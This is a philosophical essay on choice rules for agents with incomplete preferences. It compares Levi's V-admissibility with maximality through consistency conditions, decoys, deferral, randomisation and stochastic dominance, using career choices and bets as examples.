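In his paper on George and Tony, Levi uses this to argue about which middle options are acceptable. He gives each man's favourite policy a score of 1 and his least favourite a score of 0. Phased withdrawal scores x for George and y for Tony. If x and y are both below 0.5, phased withdrawal is closer to the worst option than to the best for both men, and Levi calls it second worst. If both are at least 0.5, he calls it second best.

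A second-worst option cannot be best on any weighted average, because it always scores below 0.5 and one of the other two policies always scores at least 0.5. A second-best option is always best, or tied for best, at equal weights. So V-admissibility, with the averages included, permits phased withdrawal when it is second best but not when it is second worst. Maximality permits it in both cases, because George and Tony disagree about every pair of policies whatever x and y are. Seidenfeld and colleagues say that pairwise choices are generally not enough to tell second best from second worst.

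Even given convexity, an option can be forbidden without being second worst, so Levi is not quite right to claim that being second worst is necessary as well as sufficient. If George gives phased withdrawal 0.6 and Tony gives it 0.1, it is not second worst on Levi's definition, because George places it nearer the top than the bottom. Yet at equal weights it scores 0.35, while the other two policies score 0.5.

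Phased withdrawal is permissible exactly when x + y ≥ 1. At equal weights it scores (x + y)/2 and the other two options score 0.5, so it at least ties with them if the condition holds. If the condition fails, it scores below both at equal weights. It also scores below Tony's favourite when Tony's view gets all the weight. The gap between it and Tony's favourite changes at a constant rate between those two weightings, so it scores lower at every weighting in between. The same reasoning applies on George's side. Levi's argument still holds after the correction, but the test is whether the two scores average at least 0.5, not whether each score is at least 0.5.

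This test does not require a common unit for the two valuations. If the woman's music valuation were multiplied by a million, c would still be 40% of the way from the worst option to the best on that valuation. The weight that produces any given ranking would change, but every weight is allowed, so the same rankings would still appear. V-admissibility can therefore exclude c even if we cannot say whether a loss in music is larger than a loss in law.

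It does require the numbers to measure distances within each valuation, not just order the options. Levi gets these distances from lotteries. On the music valuation, c scores 4 because it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of b. If the music valuation were only a ranking, with a above c and c above b, we could just as well give c a score of 9, and likewise for law. At equal weights, c would then be best. The case against c therefore depends on the claim that the woman's values settle how far c falls short of the best option on each valuation.

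### Levi's case against the maximalists

In his 1999 paper, Levi uses gambles to argue more generally against people he calls maximalists, including Sen and the philosopher Hans Herzberger. In his example, exactly one of two hypotheses, H1 and H2, is true, and the agent regards every probability of H1 from 0 to 1 as permissible. She values money linearly and must choose among two gambles, G1 and G2, and a safe option, R.

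| | If H1 is true | If H2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| G1, first version | $55 | −$45 |
| G2, first version | −$45 | $55 |
| G1, second version | $45 | −$55 |
| G2, second version | −$55 | $45 |
| R, both versions | $0 | $0 |

In the first version, the expected values of the two gambles add up to $10 at every probability, so one of them is always worth at least $5 and R is never best. In the second, they add up to −$10, and R is best whenever the probability of H1 is between 0.45 and 0.55. If we add 45 to every payoff in the first version and divide by ten, we get the earlier example with c at (4.5, 4.5). Doing the same with 55 in the second version gives c at (5.5, 5.5).

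E-admissibility forbids R in the first version and permits it in the second. Maximality permits R in both, because the agent has no preference between any two options in either version. Levi objects that a maximalist ignores information about value that is plainly relevant to the choice.

A maximalist could answer that permissions should depend only on preferences, and that the agent's preferences are the same in both versions. But they are the same only for the three options on the menu. In the first version she would prefer a fair coin flip between G1 and G2 to R, and in the second she would prefer R to the coin flip. Her preferences therefore differ between the versions, although the coin flip may not be available to her. To dismiss this difference, the maximalist has to argue that only preferences between available options matter.

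Levi's second objection is that maximality drops the requirement not to choose an option one knows is not best. If an agent has one definite probability for H1 but cannot work out what it is, she still knows in the first version that R is not best, since one of the gambles is better at any probability. Levi concludes that she ought not to choose R. He thinks the same requirement applies to an agent with many permissible probabilities, and he compares her to someone forming beliefs, who should never judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

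But knowing that an option is not best is not always enough to reject it. Suppose the woman were sure that one of her two original valuations was right, and c scored 6 on both. She would know that c was not best, but taking it might still be sensible, because either of the other options could turn out to score 0. The case against R in the first version is that it would not be best however she divided her confidence between H1 and H2. Levi's objection is sound when put this way, and it shows how much his rule depends on convexity.

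Levi had allowed maximality in certain special cases in a 1980 book, but he withdrew the concession after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld. He returned to the subject in *Why Rational Agents Should Not Be Liberal Maximizers* (2008). The title recalls Herzberger, who had called maximal options optimal in a "liberal" sense.

### Is the middle option a reasonable compromise?

Many people would still be tempted by c at (4, 4), which offers the woman some music and some law and is not worthless on either valuation. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed that an agent facing uncertainty should choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility. That option is R in both versions of Levi's example. The corresponding choice for the woman is c, which has a minimum of 4, compared with 0 for each of the others. Peter Walley, who defended maximality for sets of probabilities, allowed this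 kind of caution without requiring it.

Levi agrees that a, b and c are not comparable overall, so he does not say that c is worse than a or b. He also allows caution, but only as a second test for choosing among options that have passed the first.

As Stewart explains, Levi regards a weighted average of two judgments as a compromise between them, and thinks that suspending judgment means allowing every such compromise. This suggests he would say that the woman can compromise between music and law by giving each some weight. But c is not best on the resulting average, whatever weights she chooses. On this view, c looks like a compromise only because it lies between the other two options.

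Maximality permits c at (4, 4), but it would also permit c at (1, 1) or (0.01, 0.01), because each of these scores is still higher than 0. Nobody would call a career that is nearly worthless on both valuations a reasonable compromise. Defending c at (4, 4) as a reasonable compromise therefore requires a rule that excludes c at (0.01, 0.01), which maximality does not do. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin propose a criterion that lets the agent limit how far a maximal option may depart from being E-admissible. This could separate the two cases, although she would have to choose the limit.

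A better defence is that she values balance for its own sake. She may want a life with both music and law in it, not just the largest weighted total of the two. V-admissibility permits c if she adds a valuation that scores each career by its lower number, since c then gets 4 and the others get 0. Levi's account allows a personal ideal of this kind to be a value commitment. If so, the original example left out one of her values, and her case does not count against the rule.

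This answer is less convincing for Levi's gambles. The safe option R does not contain a little of each hypothesis, and an agent who takes it for its minimum is being cautious about her own uncertainty. Scoring each gamble by its lowest expected value does not compute expected utility from any one probability function, so Levi cannot add it to her valuations. He can only tell her to apply her caution after she has excluded R. If she thinks that not knowing the probabilities is a good reason to play safe, she will reject E-admissibility, even though she knows that at every probability she considers permissible, some gamble is better than R.

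## How permissible options change when the menu grows or shrinks

When the law firm raised its offer, Y became impermissible and X stayed permissible. Economists study such changes with consistency conditions, which limit how the permissible options on one menu can differ from those on another. Four of these conditions are enough to distinguish maximality, V-admissibility and choosing by a complete ranking.

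### Four consistency conditions

Let C(S) be the set of options that a choice rule permits from a menu S, and let T be a larger menu that contains everything in S.

Contraction consistency requires that if a rule permits x from a menu T, it also permits x from any subset S of T that contains x. For example, if the woman may choose X from {X, Y, Y+}, she may still choose it after the firm withdraws Y+. Sen called this condition "property alpha". Other writers call it Chernoff's condition, heritage or the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

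Expansion consistency, Sen's property gamma, requires that if x is permissible in each of two menus, it is also permissible in their union. For example, if someone may choose career X from {X, Y} and from {X, Y+}, she may also choose it from {X, Y, Y+}.

Property beta requires that if two options are both permissible in a menu, then either both or neither are permissible when the menu grows. For example, if X and Y are both permissible in {X, Y}, then either both or neither must be permissible after Y+ is added.

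The Aizerman condition requires that removing impermissible options never makes another impermissible option permissible. Formally, if the smaller menu S still contains every option in C(T), then C(S) contains nothing outside C(T). Suppose the firm offers the same legal job at three salaries, and the woman may take only the highest. If the firm withdraws the middle offer, the lowest must remain impermissible.

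All four conditions compare menus while the agent's beliefs and values stay fixed. In Sen's example, a man would visit an acquaintance for tea but stays home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. This seems to violate contraction consistency, but the condition does not apply because the longer menu changed his beliefs. Stewart warns against defending such choices by treating the same option as a different one on each menu. No option would then appear on two menus, so no choice could violate any of the conditions.

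### Testing the rules

The results below are for finite menus and assume that strict preference is transitive.

| | Best option on a complete ranking | Maximality | V-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expansion consistency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Property beta | Yes | No | No |
| Aizerman condition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maximality and V-admissibility both satisfy contraction consistency, which means that if an option x is permissible in a menu T, it is also permissible in any smaller menu S that contains x and is drawn from T. If the agent prefers nothing in T to x, she prefers nothing in S to x, so maximality still permits x. If x is best in T on some valuation, it is also best in S on that valuation, so V-admissibility still permits x.

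Maximality satisfies expansion consistency because if the agent prefers nothing in either menu to x, she prefers nothing in their union to x. V-admissibility can violate it because x may be best on a different valuation in each menu. The orchestra job c, which scores 4 on both valuations, beats the clarinettist's career on the law valuation and the lawyer's career on the music valuation. It is permissible when only one of those careers is available, but impermissible when both are, because it is then not best on any valuation.

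Both rules violate property beta in the original trio, since X and Y are both permissible when they are the only options, but Y becomes impermissible when Y+ is added while X remains permissible. Any preferential gap leads to the same violation. Suppose the agent has a gap between x and y that persists when y is either improved or worsened. Of the original and changed versions of y, call the better one "high" and the worse one "low". Both x and low are permissible when they are the only options. If we add high, low becomes impermissible but x does not, because the agent has no preference between x and high. An agent who follows either rule and satisfies property beta on every menu therefore has no preferential gaps.

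To prove the Aizerman condition, suppose that S contains every option in C(T), and that x is in S but is impermissible in T. We need to show that x is also impermissible in S. Under maximality with transitive preferences, the agent prefers some permissible option in T to x, as we saw earlier. That option is also in S, so x is impermissible there. Under V-admissibility, take any valuation v and let z be an option that is best in T on v. Then z is permissible in T, so it is also in S. Since x is not best in T on v, z scores higher than x, so x is not best in S on v either. This holds for every valuation, so x is impermissible in S.

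The proof for maximality relies on transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, is permitted to choose only A from the three. If B is removed, maximality permits C as well.

### What a new option can do

Maximality and V-admissibility both satisfy contraction consistency, so adding options to a menu never makes an impermissible option permissible, though it can make a permissible option impermissible. Removing options can therefore make a remaining option permissible, but never impermissible.

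Under maximality, adding options to the menu makes a permissible option impermissible only if the agent prefers one of the new options to it, whereas under V-admissibility this can happen even if she prefers none of them to it. For example, when the clarinettist's career is already available, adding the lawyer's offer makes the orchestra job impermissible under V-admissibility.

But under either rule, adding options doesn't change which options are permissible if all the new ones are impermissible in the larger menu T. The smaller menu S then contains everything in C(T). Contraction consistency implies that every option in C(T) is in C(S), and the Aizerman condition implies the converse, so C(S) = C(T). So if adding options makes an old one impermissible, at least one of the new options must be permissible.

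This makes it safe to discard impermissible options along the way. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied a condition that expresses the idea exactly. A rule is path independent if, for any two menus S and S′,

C(S ∪ S′) = C(C(S) ∪ C(S′)).

A committee that follows a path-independent rule can divide job applicants into groups, use the rule to make a shortlist from each group and apply it again to the combined shortlists. It will reach the same permissible applicants however it forms the groups. Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) explain that if a firm's rule for accepting contracts is not path independent, the outcome can depend on the order in which the firm reviews them. The firm may then regret rejecting some offers, and whoever sets the order can practise favouritism.

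Any rule that satisfies contraction consistency and the Aizerman condition is path independent. Suppose a menu is split into groups S and S′, and U combines their shortlists, C(S) ∪ C(S′). By contraction consistency, every option that is permissible in the full menu is also permissible in its own group, so U contains it. Moving from the full menu to U therefore removes only impermissible options, and under the two conditions this leaves the set of permissible options unchanged. The converse also holds, a result that Yokote and colleagues credit to Mark Aizerman and Andrew Malishevski in 1981. Maximality and V-admissibility are both path independent, so concerns about the order of review give no reason to choose one over the other.

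### Choice by pairs and choice by several rankings

Pairs determine a choice rule when an option x is permissible in a menu exactly if it is permissible in every pair containing x and another option from that menu. As *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) recounts, Sen used contraction and expansion consistency in 1971 to characterise the rules that a single relation between pairs of options can generate. For rules that permit something from every non-empty finite menu, these two conditions ensure that pairs determine the rule. If x is permissible in a menu, contraction consistency makes it permissible in each of those pairs. Conversely, if x is permissible in each pair, expansion consistency makes it permissible in their union, which is the whole menu.

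We can then say the agent prefers x to y when only x is permissible in {x, y}. The rule is maximality for this preference relation. The relation has no cycles, because a cycle would leave some menu with no permissible option. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, credits this version of the theorem to Thomas Schwartz and describes it as the standard model of choice with incomplete preferences.

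With the Aizerman condition, strict preferences must also be transitive. Suppose the agent prefers x to y and y to z. Only x is permissible when all three are available, and by the Aizerman condition, removing y cannot make z permissible. So only x is permissible in {x, z}, which means she prefers x to z. Maximality with transitive strict preferences is therefore the only kind of rule that always permits something and satisfies contraction consistency, expansion consistency and the Aizerman condition.

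Sen also proved that contraction consistency and property beta together characterise choice by a complete ranking. Accepting both as requirements of rationality therefore rules out preferential gaps, so a defender of incomplete preferences has to reject property beta. The defender gives up little by doing so, because even if the woman may choose either career, it does not follow that a better legal job would be better than both.

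Aizerman and Malishevski proved another theorem, which Stewart states for a finite stock of options. A rule satisfies contraction consistency and the Aizerman condition exactly when, for some finite collection of complete rankings, the permissible options on each menu are those that come first on at least one ranking. Lahiri's *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting* gives a simpler proof by induction. On a finite stock of options, every path-independent rule that always permits something is therefore V-admissibility for some set of valuations.

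This includes maximality, for which all the completions of the agent's preferences are a suitable set of rankings. In this sense maximality is a special case of V-admissibility, in which the rankings are varied enough to satisfy expansion consistency. But the theorem provides only rankings, which any numbers in the same order represent equally well, so it does not determine how far the orchestra job falls short of the best career on each of the woman's valuations.

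Recovering the rankings also requires menus slightly larger than pairs. An abstract from UC Irvine (2019) describes a method by the economist Igor Kopylov for finding the smallest set of rankings that explains an agent's choices. If k rankings are enough, the method needs only menus of up to k + 1 options. An observer could therefore recover two rankings from the woman's choices using menus of at most three careers. For at least 95% of the choice rules that two rankings can explain, only one pair of rankings explains the choices.

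### De Bock's result for bets

We can say more about where the two rules diverge when the options are bets whose payoffs depend on an uncertain state of the world. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) starts from background conditions that both rules satisfy. For example, adding the same payoffs to every bet on the menu makes no difference, and a bet that is better than another stays better when its payoffs are reduced by some small enough amount.

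De Bock proves that a rule satisfying the background conditions is maximality for some set of probability functions exactly when choices from pairs determine it, and E-admissibility for some such set exactly when it satisfies a condition called mixing. Under mixing, an agent who would reject a bet if certain averages of its rivals were added to the menu must also reject it without them. In Ellsberg's urn, averaging the payoffs of f and g gives a bet that pays $3 on red and $1.50 on yellow or blue. This is better than h, which pays $1.50 on every colour. Mixing therefore requires the agent to reject h when f and g are both available, even if their average is not.

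A rule that satisfies mixing, pairwise determination and the background conditions maximises expected utility for a single probability function. So if an agent has more than one probability function, maximality and E-admissibility permit different options from some menu of bets. The two rules can still coincide when every completion of her preferences counts as a valuation, because some completions rank bets in ways that don't match expected utility under any probability function.

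Maximality and E-admissibility disagree on some menus. Suppose two of the agent's probability functions give some bet different expected values. By subtracting a fixed sum from its payoffs and changing the stakes, we can make its expected value £1 under one function and −£1 under the other. The agent must take this bet, take the other side of it or accept a sure loss of 50p. The expected values of the two sides add up to zero, so under every probability function at least one side is worth zero or more. The sure loss is therefore never best, and E-admissibility forbids it. But each side is worth −£1 under one of the two functions, so the agent prefers neither side to the sure loss, and maximality permits it.

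### Caution as a second test

Among V-admissible options, Levi lets an agent apply a cautious second test called security, which selects the option with the highest minimum score. V-admissibility satisfies contraction consistency when it is used alone, but the combination does not. Suppose the woman is considering these three careers:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| First valuation (music) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
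| Second valuation (law) | 1 | 10 | 4 |

If only p and r are available, both are V-admissible, since p is best on the music valuation and r on the law valuation. p's lowest score is 1 and r's is 4, so the security test selects r.

If q is also available, r is no longer best on either valuation. Nor is it best on any weighted average of the two, because at every weight either p or q scores at least 5.2. Only p and q are V-admissible, and their lowest scores are 1 and 0, so the test selects p. Adding q makes p permissible again by ruling out r, which had beaten p on security, even though q itself remains impermissible.

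The combined rule is not path independent either. If the woman compares two of the careers, keeps the winner and compares it with the third, she ends up with r whichever pair she starts with, but if she considers all three together, she ends up with p.

Stewart applies the security test to the bets on Ellsberg's urn. It selects h from {f, h} because h always pays $1.50 and f may pay nothing. When g is added to the menu, E-admissibility excludes h, and f becomes permissible because it ties with g on security.

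A follower of Levi could defend each step, since caution is used only to choose among V-admissible careers. When q is available, r is not best on any weighting, so its greater security does not count. But the woman would choose r over p on Monday and p over r on Tuesday because of an offer she will not accept. Unlike the man invited to tea, she has learned nothing new about her options. If caution was a good enough reason to prefer r on Monday, it is hard to see why it should no longer matter on Tuesday.

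The problem does not arise if the security test comes after maximality. The woman has no preference between any two of the three careers, so all three are maximal and the test selects r, as it did from {p, r}. More generally, with finitely many valuations, if she prefers y to x, then y has a higher lowest score than x. An option with the highest lowest score on the menu is therefore always maximal, and applying maximality first makes no difference. She is choosing by a complete ranking of the options by their lowest scores, which satisfies all four conditions. Levi would object that this permits middle options that are not best on any weighting. A cautious agent has to either allow such options or accept the inconsistency with p, q and r.

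### Decoys

In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people are more likely to choose option A over option B when the menu also includes a decoy that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Maximality does not predict this attraction effect, because adding an impermissible option does not change which other options are permissible.

Gerasimou proposes a rule that does predict it. An option is permissible if the agent prefers it to at least one other option on the menu and prefers no option on the menu to it. If she has no preferences between any of the options, they are all permissible.

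Suppose the woman can choose between X and Y+. She has no preference between them, so Gerasimou's rule permits both. Now suppose the firm also keeps its original offer, Y, available. She prefers Y+ to Y but does not prefer X to anything, so only Y+ is permissible. Adding the decoy Y rules out X, although she would never choose Y and does not prefer it to X.

The orchestra could undo the effect by offering a decoy of its own. Suppose it adds X−, the clarinettist's career on worse terms, and she cannot compare X− with either legal job. She prefers X to X−, so X is permissible again, along with Y+. This violates contraction consistency, because X is permissible when all four options are available but not after the orchestra withdraws X−. Gerasimou gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which w is preferred to x and y is preferred to z. The paper lists the permissible options as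 w and z, but the rule permits w and y, because z is worse than y.

The order of comparison also matters. If the woman first compares the two legal jobs and discards Y, she can then choose either X or Y+. If she considers all three options together, she can choose only Y+.

Gerasimou finds it somewhat surprising that the rule leads to less consistent choices than maximality, even though it requires more reasons for choosing an option. But being better than Y is not a reason to choose Y+ over X. If it were, it would be an equally good reason to choose Y+ over a career that was far better than all of them, if the woman could not compare that career with anything else. The rule may describe how people choose, which is Gerasimou's main purpose, but it is a poor guide to what she should do. It would let whoever writes the menu steer her choice by adding options that nobody should take.

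### Choosing nothing

People who cannot compare their options sometimes choose none of them. A second version of Gerasimou's decoy rule allows for this by permitting nothing unless some option passes both tests. It permits neither X nor Y+ when they are the only options, but permits Y+ once Y is added. Gerasimou uses it to explain an experiment by Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson, who found that the attraction effect was stronger when people could choose nothing. Many of them chose nothing until the decoy appeared, and most then took the option better than the decoy.

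Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, develops a more cautious rule, under which the agent chooses an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. The paper opens its discussion with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias at a bookshop. He had trouble choosing between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

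This rule satisfies contraction consistency, expansion consistency and property beta. It fails the Aizerman condition, because it permits nothing when both encyclopedias are available but permits the first when the shop has only that one. Under this rule, an observer can also tell a gap from indifference by watching what the agent does. If she is indifferent between two options, the rule permits both or neither whenever both are available, whereas if she has a gap between them, she never chooses either while the other is available. Gerasimou contrasts this with a test by Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok, which detects gaps from inconsistencies among the choices an agent does make.

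Whether deferral is rational depends partly on whether we count it as an option. In an earlier paper, Gerasimou argues against counting it when an agent defers because her preferences are incomplete. Suppose an agent prefers w to x and y, cannot compare w with z, and chooses only when one option is better than all the others. She takes w from {w, x, y} and defers when offered {w, z}. If we add deferral to both menus as an ordinary option, she seems to prefer w to deferral in one menu and deferral to w in the other. Gerasimou thinks this misrepresents her, since she has not compared w with deferral and judged deferral better. Stewart is inclined to count deferral as an option, because a person who can decline everything on the menu can choose to decline, and a menu that leaves this out does not describe her situation accurately.

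Stewart's view seems right about what an agent should do. Schelling would rather have had either encyclopedia than neither, so he was in much the same position as Sen's donkey, though with less at stake. Once leaving without a book is on the menu, maximality forbids it and permits buying either encyclopedia. Gerasimou accepts that deferring can be objectively worse than taking any of the available options, and cites evidence from the psychologist Mary Frances Luce that people defer partly because they expect to regret a bad choice and blame themselves for it. Schelling made a mistake if avoiding that regret was worth less to him than an encyclopedia, but if it was worth more, leaving was not his worst option.

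### Should pairs settle larger menus?

Stewart quotes a slogan of the traditional theory of choice from the philosopher Hans Rott, "Rational choice is relational choice", which expresses the view that an option's permissibility should depend only on how it compares with each of the others. Maximality fits this view, and it excludes an option only when another available option is better. V-admissibility excludes the orchestra job even though the woman prefers neither of the other careers to it. A maximalist will ask why she cannot justify choosing it when both other careers are available, if she could justify choosing it over either one.

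One answer is that the two justifications rely on different valuations. She can justify choosing the orchestra job over the clarinettist's career by giving priority to law, and choosing it over the lawyer's career by giving priority to music, but neither priority would justify choosing it over both. Similarly, an athlete who beats a runner at swimming and a swimmer at running may still win neither event when all three compete.

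The maximalist can reply that an option is permissible because there is no decisive reason against it, and that the woman can lack such a reason without settling how much weight to give music or law. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that only a preference for one particular rival can provide a decisive reason. The sure-loss case suggests otherwise. The agent knows that on every probability function she accepts, one side of the bet is better than losing 50p, so she has good reason to reject the sure loss even though she cannot say which side is better.

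De Bock interprets rejecting a bet as being convinced that at least one other bet on the menu is better, even if the agent doesn't know which one. When values conflict, there may be no fact about which career is better than the orchestra job, so V-admissibility relies on the weaker claim that, on every weighting the agent accepts, some career is better.

Stewart discusses a different response, due to Jeff Helzner. When an agent has only one probability function, her choices satisfy all four conditions. When she is in doubt between several, she can violate property beta and expansion consistency, as in the case of Ellsberg's urn. Helzner links this to Charles Peirce's view that doubt is an irritant that prompts us to inquire. On this account, she can treat the violations as a sign that she would benefit from finding out more about the urn. That is reasonable advice when she can find out more,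 but she may have to bet first. A maximalist with the same doubts would also satisfy expansion consistency, so satisfying it does not show that an agent has resolved her doubts.

A rule can also rely on pairwise choices without satisfying contraction consistency. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe an agent with two rankings. One contains only the preferences she is sure of and may be incomplete. The other records what she chooses from every pair, including the hard ones, and may contain cycles. Their rule first removes any option she is sure is worse than another on the menu. From the remaining options, it selects the smallest group in which every member beats every option outside the group in a pairwise choice.

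Suppose the woman has no sure preferences among music, law and teaching, but when she has to choose between two of them, she picks music over law, law over teaching and teaching over music. Nishimura and Ok's rule permits all three careers when all are available, since no smaller group beats everything outside it. When teaching is unavailable, the rule permits only music. Adding teaching back makes law permissible again. The rule satisfies the Aizerman condition, but its results depend on choices she made while unsure.

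Whether pairwise preferences should determine which options are permissible in larger menus depends on what the agent's values contain. If she has only a partial ranking, maximality uses all the information she has. If her values also determine how far each option falls short of the best, a rule based only on pairwise preferences ignores that information. Expansion consistency is therefore too strong to impose on every agent.

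## Lotteries and randomising between options that cannot be ranked

The clarinettist's career a scores 10 on one of the woman's valuations and 0 on the other, and the lawyer's career b has the reverse scores. The orchestra job c scores 4 on both. Maximality permits all three options, while V-admissibility excludes c. If she can also let a fair coin decide between a and b, and a lottery's score on each valuation is its expected score, the coin flip scores 5 on both. She prefers it to c, so maximality now excludes c too.

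If the agent can toss a coin, maximality also rules out other options that it had seemed too permissive in allowing. In Ellsberg's urn case, tossing a coin to choose between the bets f and g is worth $2 however many of the balls are blue, which is better than the $1.50 from h. An agent who has to take one side of a bet or lose 50p can toss a coin to choose the side. Her expected payoff is then zero under every probability function she accepts, so she prefers the toss to the sure loss.

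But the woman has the lottery as an option only if she can bind herself to the coin's result, or if someone else will hold her to it. Otherwise she can still choose any of the three careers after the toss, so she faces the original menu again.

### Menus that contain every mixture

Maximality and V-admissibility permit the same lotteries when the menu contains every lottery over some finite set of options, the valuations score lotteries by expected value, and the set of valuations is convex and bounded and includes its boundary. Two valuations and all their weighted averages form such a set. Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities contains a version of this result.

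To see why it holds, take a lottery x from the menu and consider a game in which one player picks a lottery y, the other picks a valuation v, and the first wins v(y) − v(x) from the second.

- x is maximal if the valuation player can always avoid losing when he moves second, because for every y there is then a valuation on which y scores no higher than x.
- x is V-admissible if he can avoid losing when he moves first, because a single valuation then works against every y.

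Moving first makes no difference here, although it is usually a disadvantage. This follows from the minimax theorem, because the lotteries and the valuations both form convex sets and the winnings are linear in each player's choice.

The result fails without the weighted averages. If the woman's only valuations are the original two, the coin flip between a and b is not best on either, so maximality permits it but V-admissibility does not. Levi's convexity requirement does not extend to valuations that combine probabilities with utilities. When she is unsure of both her probabilities and her utilities, the theorem therefore does not guarantee that maximality and E-admissibility agree, even if she can choose any lottery.

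A lottery never scores higher than the best of its possible outcomes, so adding lotteries to a menu cannot stop an option from being best on a given valuation. Under the same conditions, V-admissibility therefore permits exactly the original options that maximality would permit if every lottery over them were available. De Bock's mixing condition expresses a similar idea. As with Levi's gambles, the disagreement about c is then about whether an unavailable lottery should count against c. A maximalist can reasonably say that she passes up nothing better by taking c when she has no coin to toss.

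### Tossing a coin and just picking

Now suppose c scores 6 on both valuations and the weighted averages count as valuations. The woman prefers c to the coin flip, which still scores 5, so both rules forbid the coin flip when c is available. Both rules permit a and b, so she may choose either music or law, but she may not toss a coin to decide between them.

Picking a or b on impulse differs from committing herself to the coin, even though an observer might give her the same even chance of each career in both cases. A choice rule assesses the options she can choose, and her impulses are not among them. If she takes a, she gets the career that is best when music has priority, whereas the coin is worse than c whatever priority she gives music. But if she knows that she will pick on impulse, with even odds, and can settle on c beforehand, then leaving the matter to impulse is the same lottery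 as the coin, and she should prefer c.

Picking at random from the permitted options can also be worse than tossing a coin between two of them. Suppose c scores only 4 and there is no coin, so maximality permits all three careers. If she picks each with probability one third, her expected score is 14/3, or about 4.7, on both valuations. A coin flip between a and b would have given her an expected score of 5.

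*Why Not Subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that choose stochastically between options when they lack a preference. Such an agent need not have compared choosing randomly with anything else. The distinction between choosing randomly and evaluating randomisation as an option matters for training artificial agents to choose stochastically.

### Two boxes and a bonus

All this assumes that the woman should prefer a lottery whenever it has a higher expected value on every valuation. A case from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) challenges that assumption. In the version in Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder*, someone has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding $20 to either one does not create one. A fair coin has determined which holiday voucher is in which of two closed boxes, and the larger box also contains $20.

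| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

On any valuation, the regular box is worth the average of the two holidays, and the larger box is worth that average plus the value of $20. The larger box therefore has a higher expected value on every valuation, so maximality and V-admissibility both require her to take it. Doody reports a similar argument from Hare (2013), that every reason to take the regular box is equally a reason to take the larger one, and the $20 is a further reason to take it.

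Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) supports the same choice without using expected values. One lottery stochastically dominates another if we can pair equal chances in the two so that the first lottery's prize is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. Here we can pair skiing plus $20 with skiing, and the beach plus $20 with the beach.

The opposing argument starts from how the coin landed. If it landed heads, the larger box contains skiing plus $20 and the regular box contains the beach holiday, and she has no preference between them. If it landed tails, she again has no preference between the contents. So she knows before opening either box that she does not prefer the larger box's contents to the regular box's. Miriam Schoenfield, who defends this side, objects that requiring the agent to take the larger box goes beyond what the agent cares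 about, which is getting something of more value.

Doody shows that a defender of this argument has to deny that an agent should always be indifferent between options that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. A third box, with no bonus, contains skiing if the coin landed heads and the beach holiday if it landed tails. The larger box is $20 better than this one either way, so she should prefer it. The third box and the regular box offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so it seems she should be indifferent between them. If so, she should prefer the larger box to the regular one. The defender therefore has to say that she has a gap between the third box and the regular box, because she knows she has one between their actual contents.

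Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should be indifferent between them. They first point out that her present attitudes need not match the ones she knows she will have later. Suppose one gamble pays a prize on heads and a slightly worse prize on tails, and another pays the same prizes the other way round. She knows she will prefer one gamble's result to the other's once she sees how the coin lands, but she should obviously be indifferent between the gambles now.

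Their main argument uses an apple and an orange, which the agent cannot rank, and some poison, which is worse than both. There are three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping the poison with one of the fruits. The agent can rank the poison against either fruit, so the swap should matter to her no more than it would with sums of money. She is therefore indifferent between gambles 1 and 4, which differ only in having the apple and the orange swapped. Both give poison in state 3, so she can ignore that state. In the other two states, both gambles give her an even chance of an apple or an orange, and she is indifferent about which state brings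 which fruit.

A defender of the regular box could reject either the transitivity of indifference or the principle that the agent may ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Both are harder to give up than the claim that she need not prefer the larger box, so the case for taking the bonus is stronger.

### Lederman's conflict

Taking the bonus does not commit anyone to preferring the coin flip to c at (4, 4). The larger box contains prizes that the agent prefers to prizes in the regular box, although in different states, whereas the coin flip is between a and b, and the woman prefers neither to c. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, asks whether such a preference can be rational. The argument uses two principles about lotteries.

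- **Negative Dominance.** If an agent prefers lottery f to lottery g, then she prefers at least one possible outcome of f to at least one possible outcome of g.
- **Independence.** An agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when, for any lottery h and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, she weakly prefers a p chance of f and otherwise h to a p chance of g and otherwise h.

If preferences are complete, Negative Dominance requires only that g be at least as good as f when every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, which hardly anyone would deny. Some proposals for artificial agents also use Negative Dominance. Independence has been standard since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work on expected utility.

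*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) presents the conflict through Mira, who collects matchsticks and marbles. The pair (x, y) represents a gain of x matchsticks and y marbles, so (0, 0) is what she has now. She always prefers more of one item when the amount of the other is fixed, but has no preference between (0, 0) and (4, −2), or between (0, 0) and (−2, 4). The Hard Game is a fair coin flip between (4, −2) and (−2, 4).

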